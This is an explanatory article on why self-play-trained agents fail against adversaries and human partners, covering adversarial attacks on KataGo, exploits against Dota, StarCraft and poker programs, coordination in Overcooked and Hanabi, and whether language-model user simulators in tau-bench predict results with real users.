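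A new adversary with less than 5% of the defended program's compute won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the repeated training made the program harder to attack. The program might do better with many more rounds of training, but finding each new attack took about 18 times as much compute as defending against it.

The third defence tested Wu's explanation. The researchers built a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image directly, without passing information across it step by step. They trained it entirely on its own games until it won two out of three against professionals. If convolutional networks were the whole problem, the new program should have handled rings correctly, but it lost 78% of games to an adapted adversary. It sometimes lost even to the original adversary, which had never trained against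 it.

Convolution may make the problem worse, but it can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because training gives a program little incentive to explore when its opponent always has the same strengths and weaknesses, but they can't rule out a more general weakness of neural networks. One way to separate these explanations would be to train the same network against much more varied opponents and see whether it still misjudges rings.

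By 2026, KataGo's developers had moved to transformer networks too. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in its announcement, *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, that the new network is significantly stronger and makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. This is progress in ordinary Go, but given the earlier transformer's losses, we shouldn't assume that the change also removes the cyclic weakness. The 2025 study of Go problems still listed adversarial attacks on KataGo among the known flaws of programs trained in this way.

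### Dota and StarCraft

OpenAI Five, a program for the five-player team game Dota 2, trained mostly against its current version and partly against older ones. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, and OpenAI then let the public play it for several days. It won 99.4% of those games (7,215 of 7,257). Its 42 losses came against 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once. Because it lost so rarely, repeated wins suggest that those teams were unusually good or had found a strategy that worked against it. Czarnecki and colleagues cite exploits that people found in OpenAI Five as an example of the problems that can remain after training.

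An earlier OpenAI program for one-on-one Dota beat leading professionals in 2017, but other players soon found ways to defeat it, including luring away the computer-controlled soldiers that normally march down the middle of the map. The program had trained against copies of itself, which apparently hadn't used this trick often enough for it to learn a response.

DeepMind tried to find such weaknesses before people did. It trained its StarCraft II program AlphaStar in a league that included exploiter agents, designed to find flaws in the main agents. The main agents then trained against the exploiters. The exploiters could be poor all-round players, like the KataGo adversary, because they only had to expose a flaw.

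A game from January 2019 shows the kind of flaw DeepMind had to guard against. An early version of AlphaStar had won ten games in a row against two professionals. One of them, Grzegorz Komincz, then beat another version in a live game by repeatedly flying a small force to the edge of its base. Each time, AlphaStar turned its whole army back, which gave Komincz time to build a stronger one. This version also had to move its view around the map as a person does, so the flaw may not have been the only reason it lost.

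Later that year, a version trained with exploiters ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's European server. The exploiters may have helped, but a high ranking can't show that they found every serious weakness, because most opponents on a public ladder play it only once or a few times and don't know they are facing a particular program.

### Poker

Poker programs are an unusually good comparison because their developers often aim directly for an unexploitable strategy. Many use counterfactual regret minimisation, a form of self-play that tracks how much better each alternative action would have done. In two-player poker, its average strategy provably approaches a Nash equilibrium.

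The full version of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em was too large for this, so developers simplified it by grouping similar hands together and allowing only a few bet sizes. The guarantee then applied to the simplified game, not to the poker that people play. If a person bet some other amount, the program had to treat it as one of the allowed sizes. Rival programs with similar bet sizes would seldom test this weakness thoroughly.

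In 2015 Carnegie Mellon University's poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals. Its predecessor had won the main annual competition between such programs in 2014. The professionals finished 732,713 chips ahead, or about 9 chips per hand, with the big blind (the larger compulsory bet) at 100 chips. The university called the result a statistical tie, so the match alone is only modest evidence that the professionals had found a weakness.

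In 2017, Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling introduced a more direct test called local best response. It uses a poker program's known strategy to work out how likely the program is to hold each possible hand. It then picks the most profitable action, assuming for simplicity that it will only check or call for the rest of the hand. The test can therefore only underestimate what the best opponent would win.

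Several leading programs from the annual competition lost more than three big blinds per hand on average to this method. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 on average, because the compulsory bets alternate between half a big blind and a whole one. The programs had done well against each other, but they were about four times as exploitable as a player who always folds.

Claudico's human opponents won only 0.09 big blinds per hand, less than a thirtieth of what local best response won against other programs. The comparison is rough because the programs differed, but it shows how much less even excellent players can win than a program could lose in the worst case. Local best response could look up exactly how a program would play every hand, while the professionals had to infer Claudico's habits from the hands they saw.

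Carnegie Mellon's next program, Libratus, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017. Each night, it calculated better responses to some of the missing bet sizes that the professionals had been using against it, so a gap they found one day might be gone the next.

### Ordinary opponents and determined ones

Despite these weaknesses, self-play produces programs that beat almost everyone who plays them in the usual way. For example, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a program for Generals.io, an online game about capturing territory with armies, learned without human games or a specially varied population of opponents. It held first place on the public one-on-one ladder for two months and beat the strongest human players. Two months at the top is better evidence than a short match because opponents on a public ladder can learn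 from their losses, but it still doesn't test the program against someone trained solely to beat it.

KataGo's results against other engines correctly predict how it will do against the next thousand people who simply sit down to play Go. A typical 17-kyu player has practically no chance against it, but the cyclic adversary, which has the same rank, usually wins. A rating far above every human's therefore doesn't guarantee that a program is safe against weak players.

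Pelrine needed the adversary's game records to learn the cyclic method, but once the attack was published, other people could copy it without training a program of their own. A network that is no longer being trained will keep making the same mistake until its developers replace it.

Human players can adjust much sooner. In 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), Shin Jin-seo says KataGo's second move in their first game completely surprised him and made all his preparation useless. He lost that game, then won the next two within days. Tseng and colleagues suggest giving Go programs a similar ability by updating them while an attacker is still looking for a weakness.

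## Why do agents that cooperate well with copies of themselves fail with human partners?

When a person playing Go against a program makes a move the program didn't predict, the move is usually bad and the program benefits. Unpredicted moves from a human partner are a bigger problem, because both players in a cooperative game share one score and a misunderstanding lowers it.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate the difference between competitive and cooperative play with two tiny games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, an agent that plans for its opponent's best reply expects 3 points but gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent chooses a branch where the best joint play earns 8 points, but its partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

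### A game with two good answers

Suppose two cooks share a narrow corridor that runs in a loop around a kitchen. Each must decide whether to walk clockwise or anticlockwise without knowing the other's choice. They collide if they choose different directions, and the clockwise route is slightly quicker. The table shows the points the team earns.

| | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes anticlockwise |
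|---|---|---|
| Agent goes clockwise | 10 | 0 |
| Agent goes anticlockwise | 0 | 9 |

The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both cooks go clockwise and one in which both go anticlockwise. Each cook's best choice depends on the other's habit. A convention is a shared habit that partners rely on but the rules don't require.

The same numbers can also describe a competitive game, in which the first player wins those points from the second. If the first player goes clockwise at random 9 times in 19, the average win is 90/19, or about 4.7 points, whatever the second player does. No strategy can average more against a perfect opponent, so a program that has found this mix doesn't need information about its opponent. The mix also guarantees an average of 4.7 points in the cooperative game, but two cooks with a shared convention earn 9 or 10.

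In a zero-sum game with several equilibria, each player can pick a strategy from any of them and the result is the same. This isn't true in the cooperative kitchen game, where a cook who follows the clockwise equilibrium and a partner who follows the anticlockwise one earn nothing.

Self-play would probably settle on clockwise here because it pays more, and the agent would earn 10 points with a copy of itself. But if 80% of people go anticlockwise, it would average only 0.2 × 10 = 2 points with them. An agent that always goes anticlockwise would earn 9 points with a copy of itself and average 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 with people. A developer who compared the two agents by their self-play scores would choose the one that does worse with people.

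Researchers often check for this problem with cross-play, which pairs agents trained separately. If half of the training runs had settled on going clockwise and half on counterclockwise, about half of the pairings would fail and the developer would notice. But if every run had learned to go clockwise, cross-play would give a perfect 10. Cross-play therefore misses conventions that all the runs share but people don't.

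### Cooking with a copy, an imitation and a person

Carroll and colleagues tested the problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. The study used five kitchen layouts, including Coordination Ring, whose loop is much like the one in the example.

The researchers recorded people playing with each other, kept 12 to 17 games per layout and divided them into two sets. They trained a network on each set to imitate the people's moves. They then trained an agent with one network as its partner and used the other, which the agent had not played with in training, in place of people in the tests. They compared this agent with one trained by self-play and one trained with a population of other agents.

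The self-play and population agents did extremely well with copies of themselves. When paired with the held-out imitation, they struggled to match even a network that simply copied human moves, while the agent trained with an imitation did much better. Sixty people then each played all five layouts with just one of the agents. The agent trained with an imitation again scored significantly higher than the other two.

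Testing with the held-out imitation therefore identified the right agent but exaggerated its advantage. With people, the agent trained with an imitation clearly outperformed its rivals in three layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by adapting. In one layout, the self-play agent kept to a particular route for delivering soup even when its partner was in the way, and people learned to move aside.

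The imitation couldn't learn this during a game because it predicts a person's next action from the current state of the game alone, as Jiang and Wang (2026) point out in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*. It would predict the same action for a stubborn partner and a flexible one if they were standing in the same place.

The imitation did reproduce some of the failures seen with people, although Carroll and colleagues call their observations speculative. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agent usually acted as if its partner would walk in one direction, and it kept colliding with partners who came the other way. In another layout, it always used the top pot and would wait there for its partner to finish a soup while the partner filled the bottom one.

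A flawed model of people can also make an agent worse. The researchers tested a planning program that calculated nearly optimal moves by assuming its partner would behave exactly like the first imitation. When they paired it with the second, it got stuck in loops. Both imitations came from the same pool of human games, so even a modest difference between the expected and actual partner was enough to make the plan fail.

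### Unfamiliar situations or different conventions?

Imitations of people behave more erratically than self-play agents, so their partners get practice in more varied situations. Training with an imitation may have helped for this reason, rather than because it resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence in *OvercookedV2* that variety matters. For each layout, they trained ten agents by ordinary self-play, then ten more that began their practice games in situations taken from games between different agents. Each agent in the second group still practised only with itself, so the agents could not agree on conventions with one another. The table gives their average scores.

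| Layout | Ordinary: with a copy | Ordinary: cross-play | Varied starts: with a copy | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the failures in Overcooked came from unfamiliar situations. The Forced Coordination results fit that conclusion very well, because varied starts almost closed the gap between scores with copies and scores with strangers. In Coordination Ring, the cross-play score doubled, but 71 points of the original 118-point gap remained, so conventions may still matter there.

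The result may also be too optimistic about people. The starting situations came from games among the same ten agents that later met in the test, so every agent had practised in the situations its future partners tended to create. A person may create different ones. Separately trained agents cooperate almost perfectly in the Cramped Room layout, yet Gessler and colleagues confused the agents from Carroll's online demonstration there just by putting plates on several counters. Some agents stood in a corner, and others repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down. These were different agents from the ones in the table, but a tester who relied on cross-play would have had no reason to look for the problem.

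In other games, varied practice isn't enough. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which only one cook can see which soup to make. That cook can press a button to show the recipe to the other, but doing so loses points. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by inventing signals, such as leaving a certain ingredient on a counter. In one such kitchen, where delivering the wrong soup also loses points, they averaged 154 points with a copy and −55 in cross-play. With varied starts, the cross-play average was still −17. An agent can recognise every situation in this kitchen and still misunderstand its partner's signals.

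### What a hint means in Hanabi

The card game Hanabi depends heavily on such signals. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build a stack in each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one, or give one of a limited number of hints, which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to tell their partner that the newest card was safe to play, a convention no person would immediately understand.

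People also read more into hints than they literally mean. To measure how much this matters, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculated the chance that each played card would fail, given only the hints' literal content and the cards the player could see. They compared this with how often the plays actually failed.

| Who played the cards | Expected failures | Actual failures |
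|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 31.4% | 5.3% |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% |
| Rule-based programs with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% |

Most of the programs played only cards that the literal hints had shown to be safe. Games between them therefore depended little on unspoken communication, which human pairs used constantly. The human pairs came from a website whose players publish a detailed system of conventions, so less experienced players probably rely less on such conventions.

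The people with AI partners played with one of three programs. Two chose hints by considering how the person would act on them, while the third simply gave informative ones. Based only on what the hints literally said, the cards people played had a similar risk of failing with each program, 38% to 41%. They actually failed 14% and 18% of the time with the first two programs and 34% with the third. People seem to have looked for an intention behind the third program's hints when there was none.

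Self-play agents also have trouble with each other. In *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu and others tested a Hanabi agent that averaged 23.99 points with a copy of itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in the random numbers used to train them. They proposed a training method, Other-Play, that stops agents from adopting arbitrary conventions. Hanabi's rules treat all colours alike, so relabelling them doesn't change the game. Other-Play in effect shuffles the colour labels between partners during training. A rule such as "red means play your newest card" then stops working, so the agent has to find signals that don't depend on the labels.

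Other-Play agents scored higher with people than self-play agents did, as cross-play had suggested. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents averaged 15.8 with members of a board game club, compared with 15 for the best rule-based agents in earlier tests. Other-Play agents score far higher with each other, so cross-play greatly overestimated how well they would score with people.

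### The partner that people prefer

A good score doesn't guarantee that people will like their partner. In 2021 Siu and others compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, a program whose hand-written rules follow common human conventions. Teams scored similarly with both, but people preferred SmartBot.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) followed this with a larger experiment, using 241 people and eight agents. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, then rated both on teamwork, trust and predictability. The researchers had already paired the agents with each other. The table covers seven of the agents, including three versions of Off-Belief Learning. The first level learns to read a partner's actions almost literally, and each higher level learns to interpret the play of the level below.

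| Agent | Average with a copy | Average with unrelated agents | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 16.4 | Low, similar to SmartBot |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 16.1 | Low |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 14.8 | Among the highest |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.2 | 13.5 | Among the highest |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 21.3 | 12.5 | Among the highest |
| SmartBot | 23.3 | 10.4 | Similar to Other-Play |
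| Random moves | 1.2 | 1.6 | Lowest |

The two agents that worked best with unrelated programs were among those that people disliked, so ranking agents by that test would mislead anyone choosing the partner people will prefer. Average scores with a copy weren't much better as a guide, since Other-Play scored well above the level 1 agent.

An agent's average score with unrelated programs had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's ratings when the random player was excluded. The team's score with the person had a correlation of 0.20. Siu and colleagues report significance tests for these figures, but the tests appear to treat every rating as independent evidence. There were only seven agents, so replacing a few of them could change the correlations considerably.

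The complaints suggest a likely cause. People could press a button whenever their partner made a questionable move. In 43% of the presses that followed a card the AI had played, the AI already knew the card was unplayable. Such moves were rare in games between the agents and may have lowered the average score only slightly, but a person who sees one may stop trusting the partner's other moves. Although the average score hides this failure, developers could easily count such moves in simulated games without a better imitation of people.

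### Training with more varied partners

One remedy is to train an agent with many different partners. In fictitious co-play, developers first train several agents by self-play and save copies at different stages, so that the copies vary in skill. They then train a new agent to work with all of them. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, added a reward for variety in the training partners' actions. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, aimed for variety in the partners' conventions.

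These populations can still leave out ordinary human behaviour. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where tomato soup takes many extra steps. Partners trained to maximise the score all learn to make onion soup. An agent trained with them disrupts the plans of a person who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. Adding more such partners wouldn't help, because the game's reward gives none of them a reason to make tomato soup.

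Fictitious co-play has worked well with people in Overcooked, where unfamiliar situations cause much of the trouble. It does much worse in Hanabi, where an agent trained this way with 36 separately trained partners averaged only 14 points out of 25 with partners that imitate people. This was a single training run, so better results may be possible, but the contrast is what one would expect if varied partners mainly provide practice in varied situations. After training with all 36, the agent still had not learned the conventions that people use.

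### Staying close to human play

Another remedy is to let an agent look for better moves while keeping it close to an imitation of people. A common way to do this is to subtract a penalty from each strategy's expected score, which grows as the strategy moves away from human play. In a simple version, the best choice gives each move a probability proportional to

P_human(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ),

where P_human(a) is how often people choose the move, Q(a) is its expected value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10%, and let λ be 1. If the moves are equally good, the agent keeps the human proportions. If the rarer move is worth one point more, its probability rises to 23%, and if it is worth five points more, to 94%. The agent therefore keeps conventions that cost it little and drops habits that cost a lot.

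In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues applied this idea to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe. Players usually can't get far without help, so even one who wants to win must cooperate with some of the others. In the version they studied, players can't send messages and have to infer each other's intentions from moves. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that self-play alone, which worked well in chess, Go and poker, isn't enough for such a game because it doesn't prepare an agent for the way people cooperate.

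One method keeps self-play but ties it to an imitation of human players. Training improves both a model of how people play and an agent that responds well to that model. Two versions of the agent played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both averaged a higher score than every other participant who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating. Staying close to human play therefore didn't prevent the agents from outperforming people.

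### Imitation partners as a shared test

The same technique can produce a stand-in for testing. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and others built imitation partners for Hanabi from about 148,000 games on hanab.live, of which 101,096 had two players. They keep these partners on their own server, and anyone who registers an agent gets one evaluation of 1,000 games. These restrictions make it harder to tune an agent to the partners' quirks.

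The two-player imitations, trained only on human data, lost all their points in 11% and 18% of games with copies of themselves, because one odd move could take them into positions that the data didn't cover. The researchers therefore continued training with self-play and penalised departures from the original imitation. The improved partners almost never scored zero and gave hints about as often as people did.

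Self-play made the networks slightly worse at predicting people. Afterward, each network's first choice matched the human move 63% of the time, down 3 percentage points for one and 8 for the other. A stand-in that recovers well from surprises is more useful in a long test, but these networks learned some of that skill from self-play and may not recover the way people do.

The two-player results were as follows:

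| Agent | Average with the imitation partners |
|---|---|
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 21.0 |
| Trained to work with an imitation | 19.4 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.0 |
| Other-Play | 13.9 |
| Imitation improved by self-play | 12.8 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.2 |
| Plain imitation | 2.1 |

The agents that used human data learned from only 1,858 two-player games, while the test partners came from the full collection. The plain imitation agent predicted human moves better than any other entry but finished last. An agent can predict what people usually do and still be a terrible partner once a game becomes unusual.

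Off-Belief Learning scored much higher than Other-Play with imitation partners, and people in Siu and colleagues' experiment also rated it more highly. Cross-play with unrelated agents had ranked Other-Play higher. The agreement between imitation partners and people is encouraging, but the comparison is loose because one test measured scores and the other measured opinions, and the two studies may not have used the same Other-Play agent.

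The imitations also represent a particular group of people. Everyone in the hanab.live data used some version of the site's conventions, whereas Siu and colleagues recruited mostly from a university's volunteer pool. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate check on their partners would be to have people play with them directly.

### Do the rankings hold with people?

Simmons, De Ath and Everson wrote in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (October 2026) that researchers rarely test directly whether cross-play rankings predict results with people. Their experiment shows that even the choice of artificial partners can change the ranking. In it, two players land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. They trained agents with four kinds of partner, including programs with human-like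 reaction times and limits on what they can perceive, and then tested every agent with new partners of all four kinds.

| What the agent trained with | Score with new partners of the same kind | Average over all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Partners with human-like limits | 203 | 251 |
| A population of other agents | 278 | 252 |
| Self-play agents at three skill levels | 280 | 244 |
| One partner that learned alongside it | 243 | 228 |

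Cross-play usually pairs agents trained by the same method, as in the middle column. By that measure, the agent trained with human-like limits is by far the worst, but it nearly matches the best when all the agents play with the same mix of partners. The rankings differ because the middle column tests each method with different partners, and this agent had the hardest ones, since partners with slow reactions are difficult for every agent.

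Simmons and colleagues plan to have 100 people play with all four types of agent and compare the results with cross-play. Three of the cross-play averages are within about 7 points of each other, so a different ranking of those three agents with people would be only weak evidence against cross-play. Cross-play more clearly predicts that the fourth agent will come last.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues report results with people in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026). They trained an agent to play Overcooked with varied partners in thousands of different kitchens. Earlier work had shown that a self-play agent gets better at working with people if it practises in many kitchens. But in a simpler task, a self-play agent trained in varied surroundings scored about half as much as the new agent when both the partner and the locations were unfamiliar.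 It had still formed its own conventions.

The new method ranked first both in cross-play and when paired with an imitation of people. Then 73 people each played one short game with it and one with each of five rival methods, and it ranked first again by a statistically significant margin. They also found it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

The table compares the rankings from studies that tested agents with both artificial partners and people.

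| Study | Artificial partner | Ranking with that partner | Ranking with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, Overcooked | Held-out imitation | Agent trained with an imitation beats self-play and population agents | Same order, smaller advantage |
| *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hanabi | Agents trained the same way | Other-Play beats self-play | Same order |
| Siu and colleagues, Hanabi | Unrelated agents | Other-Play and Any-Play beat Off-Belief agents | Reversed, by people's ratings |
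| Zhang and colleagues, Overcooked | Cross-play and an imitation | New method first | New method first of six |

Three of the four rankings hold up, but this is weaker support than it looks. Even if cross-play results were unrelated to results with people, the cross-play winner in Zhang and colleagues' study would have had a one-in-six chance of coming first with people. The human test also left out ordinary self-play, so we can't tell whether tests with artificial partners would have correctly predicted how it does with people.

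Each of the three studies that found agreement also presented a new method, and that method performed best. Researchers have less reason to publish a new method that does well in cross-play and then disappoints with people. Siu and colleagues, who found the reversal, were comparing existing agents. However, they measured preference rather than points, so the disagreement may be more about what makes a good partner than about who scores best.

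The human tests in this field are also small. Sarkar and colleagues recruited 25 people. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used 40, who each played six rounds with different agents. Studies of this size can detect a large difference between the best and worst methods, but often can't reliably rank the methods in between. A developer choosing between two similar agents therefore has little evidence that the one with the slightly better cross-play score will work better with people.

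## Do language models playing the user predict results with real users?

A customer who asks an AI assistant to exchange a keyboard is in much the same position as a Hanabi partner. The customer and the assistant both want the exchange to succeed, but only the customer knows which item to return and what should replace it, so the assistant has to find out by talking. Developers usually test assistants on such tasks with a user simulator. Unlike the imitation partners in Hanabi and Overcooked, most of these simulators were not specially trained to imitate people.

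### How τ-bench works

The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and others introduced in 2024. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, reproduce one of the shop tasks. The customer has received a mechanical keyboard and a smart thermostat, and wants to exchange the keyboard for one with clicky switches and the thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky keyboard that is also full size with an RGB backlight, the customer would rather exchange only the thermostat. The test runs as follows:

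1. The simulator gets these instructions, along with the customer's order number and postcode. The agent (the usual name for the assistant in these tests) can't see them.
2. The two models exchange messages. The agent also has the shop's rules and a set of tools for searching and changing its database.
3. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer asked for, such as the size of a refund.
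4. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

The agent's score therefore depends partly on how the user behaves. A simulator might state every condition in its first message, while a person might mention only the clicky switches and then accept a smaller keyboard that has them. The agent would then exchange both the keyboard and the thermostat, and it would fail if the correct final state has only a new thermostat.

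### People in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues gave 18 of the shop tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They recruited about 40 people for most of their nine groups, and each person did four tasks by chatting with an agent based on GPT-4o. Participants followed the same instructions as the simulator, without names or descriptions of the customer's personality.

The researchers first ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five, so the simulated success rate across them is exactly 50%. For each group of people, they calculated a calibration error, which is the average absolute gap between the simulated and human success rates at each level of difficulty and would be zero for a perfect simulator.

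| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

For American speakers of Standard English, the simulator predicted the overall success rate almost exactly. But its predictions were too high at some levels of difficulty and too low at others, and these errors cancelled out.

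Speakers of African American Vernacular English succeeded 11.2 percentage points less often than speakers of Standard English. The gap remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over it was almost 19 points, but only 22 speakers of the dialect were in that age group. The researchers recruited only Black participants for this dialect and only white participants for Standard English, so they can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. The differences between countries were smaller and could be due to chance.

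The choice of simulator also affected the score. On all 115 shop tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. The newer model may have seen the benchmark during training, which could explain part of the difference. A developer who switched simulators between two tests could easily mistake a 9-point change for an improvement in the agent.

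Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was responsible. The agent alone caused 49% of the failures with simulated users but 24% of those with people. The user alone caused 40% of the failures with simulated users and 62% of those with people, often by misunderstanding something or following only some of the instructions. A developer who saw only the failures with simulated users would probably work on the agent's mistakes and do too little to help confused customers.

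However, the experiment may have caused some of the human failures. A participant can misread a written brief about somebody else's thermostat, but a real customer knows what they bought and why they want to return it.

### Customers who are too cooperative

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States play the user in all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Together, the participants completed the full set three times. The researchers then had 31 language models play the user in the same tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations.

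The table shows some of the differences between the participants' messages and those of one simulator, GPT-4o.

| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same details in full sentences. Its message also said, unprompted, that it didn't remember the order number. It then confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. GPT-4o finished in three turns, compared with eight for the participant.

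A simulated user's cooperation doesn't always help the agent. In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong booking, and the human participant repeated that it was wrong. In a similar situation, GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just said was for a different trip.

The human success rate may also overestimate how often an agent would succeed with real customers. Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations that another language model judged to be good role-play. Of the 51 decisions they checked, 15 were rejections, and a researcher considered six of those rejected conversations acceptable. Such a filter may remove some of the careless or confusing users an agent would meet in practice.

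### Too easy or too hard?

The two studies seem to disagree about the direction of the error. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users generally made the tasks too easy, while Seshadri and colleagues reported that their simulator underrated the agent on the hardest tasks. On the three tasks the agent never completed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. The simulator overrated the agent on moderately difficult tasks, where a simulated success rate of 60% corresponded to 39.0% with people.

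On average, though, the simulator in the second study was also too easy compared with real Americans, at 50% against 45.2%. The calibration error for all the American participants was 15.1 points, with the six levels of difficulty counting about equally. That total combines overestimates and underestimates, and the overestimates are 4.8 points larger, so they must come to about 10 points and the underestimates to about 5. The hardest level alone contributes 30.8/6, or 5.1 points, to the underestimates. It therefore accounts for practically all of them, and the simulator was too easy, or about right, at every other level.

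At the hardest level, where the success rate with simulated users was zero, the simulator could only underestimate success with real users. Some of the three tasks may also have been placed at that level by chance, since a task that succeeds 20% of the time with simulated users has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. Repeating the simulated conversations on the same tasks would probably shrink the gap. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap at the 60% level, where it could have pushed the simulated success rate either up or down, but that result also comes from only three tasks.

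Simulated users can also be harder for an agent to deal with than real people. Zhou and colleagues included four models that other developers had trained specifically to simulate users or to talk like people, and the agent did worse with all four than with people. One of the four sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer service agent. The researchers attribute the agent's worse results to the models' limited ability to follow complicated instructions rather than to greater realism.

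A simulator that is both too cooperative and bad at following its instructions could therefore produce the right success rate by accident. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error of the 31 simulators, 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about how far one batch of human participants typically differed from the others. But on an index that combines success rates, behaviour and ratings of the agent, it scored 60.3 out of 100 and came fourth from last. The best simulator scored 76.0 and people scored 92.7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's low calibration error may also be partly luck, since it was the lowest of 31.

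Both studies tested people with only one agent, so they can't show whether simulated users would rank several agents correctly.

### Why assistants make easy customers

Developers train chat models to be useful assistants, and much of that training carries over when the model plays the customer. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIMESIS* that assistant models learn to be helpful and explicit, whereas real users may be ambiguous, impatient or uncooperative. A good assistant answers the whole question, keeps things in order and stays polite when the other side makes a mistake, and a customer who does all of this is very easy to serve.

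The simulator also has its entire brief available at every turn and can copy an order number from it without error. It has nothing else to do and loses nothing if the conversation runs long. A real user may be reading the details from an email on a phone and deciding which ones are worth typing.

If assistant training causes the problem, a more capable model won't necessarily play a customer more realistically. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models tended to behave more like people among OpenAI's GPT models, but not reliably in other families. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 on their index of similarity to people, below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 66.0.

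Telling a model to behave less like an assistant has mixed results. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On a set of 50 tasks, the share of messages with a polite phrase fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the share expressing emotion fell. The calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29, which means the model became worse at predicting the agent's success.

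Seshadri and colleagues tested a single instruction telling the simulator to use polite phrases sparingly. The simulator then matched speakers of African American Vernacular English better and speakers of Standard English worse. The measured difficulty of 11 of the 18 tasks also changed, but many of those changes could be due to chance, because a task with a 50% chance of success would get different numbers of successes in two sets of five attempts about 75% of the time.

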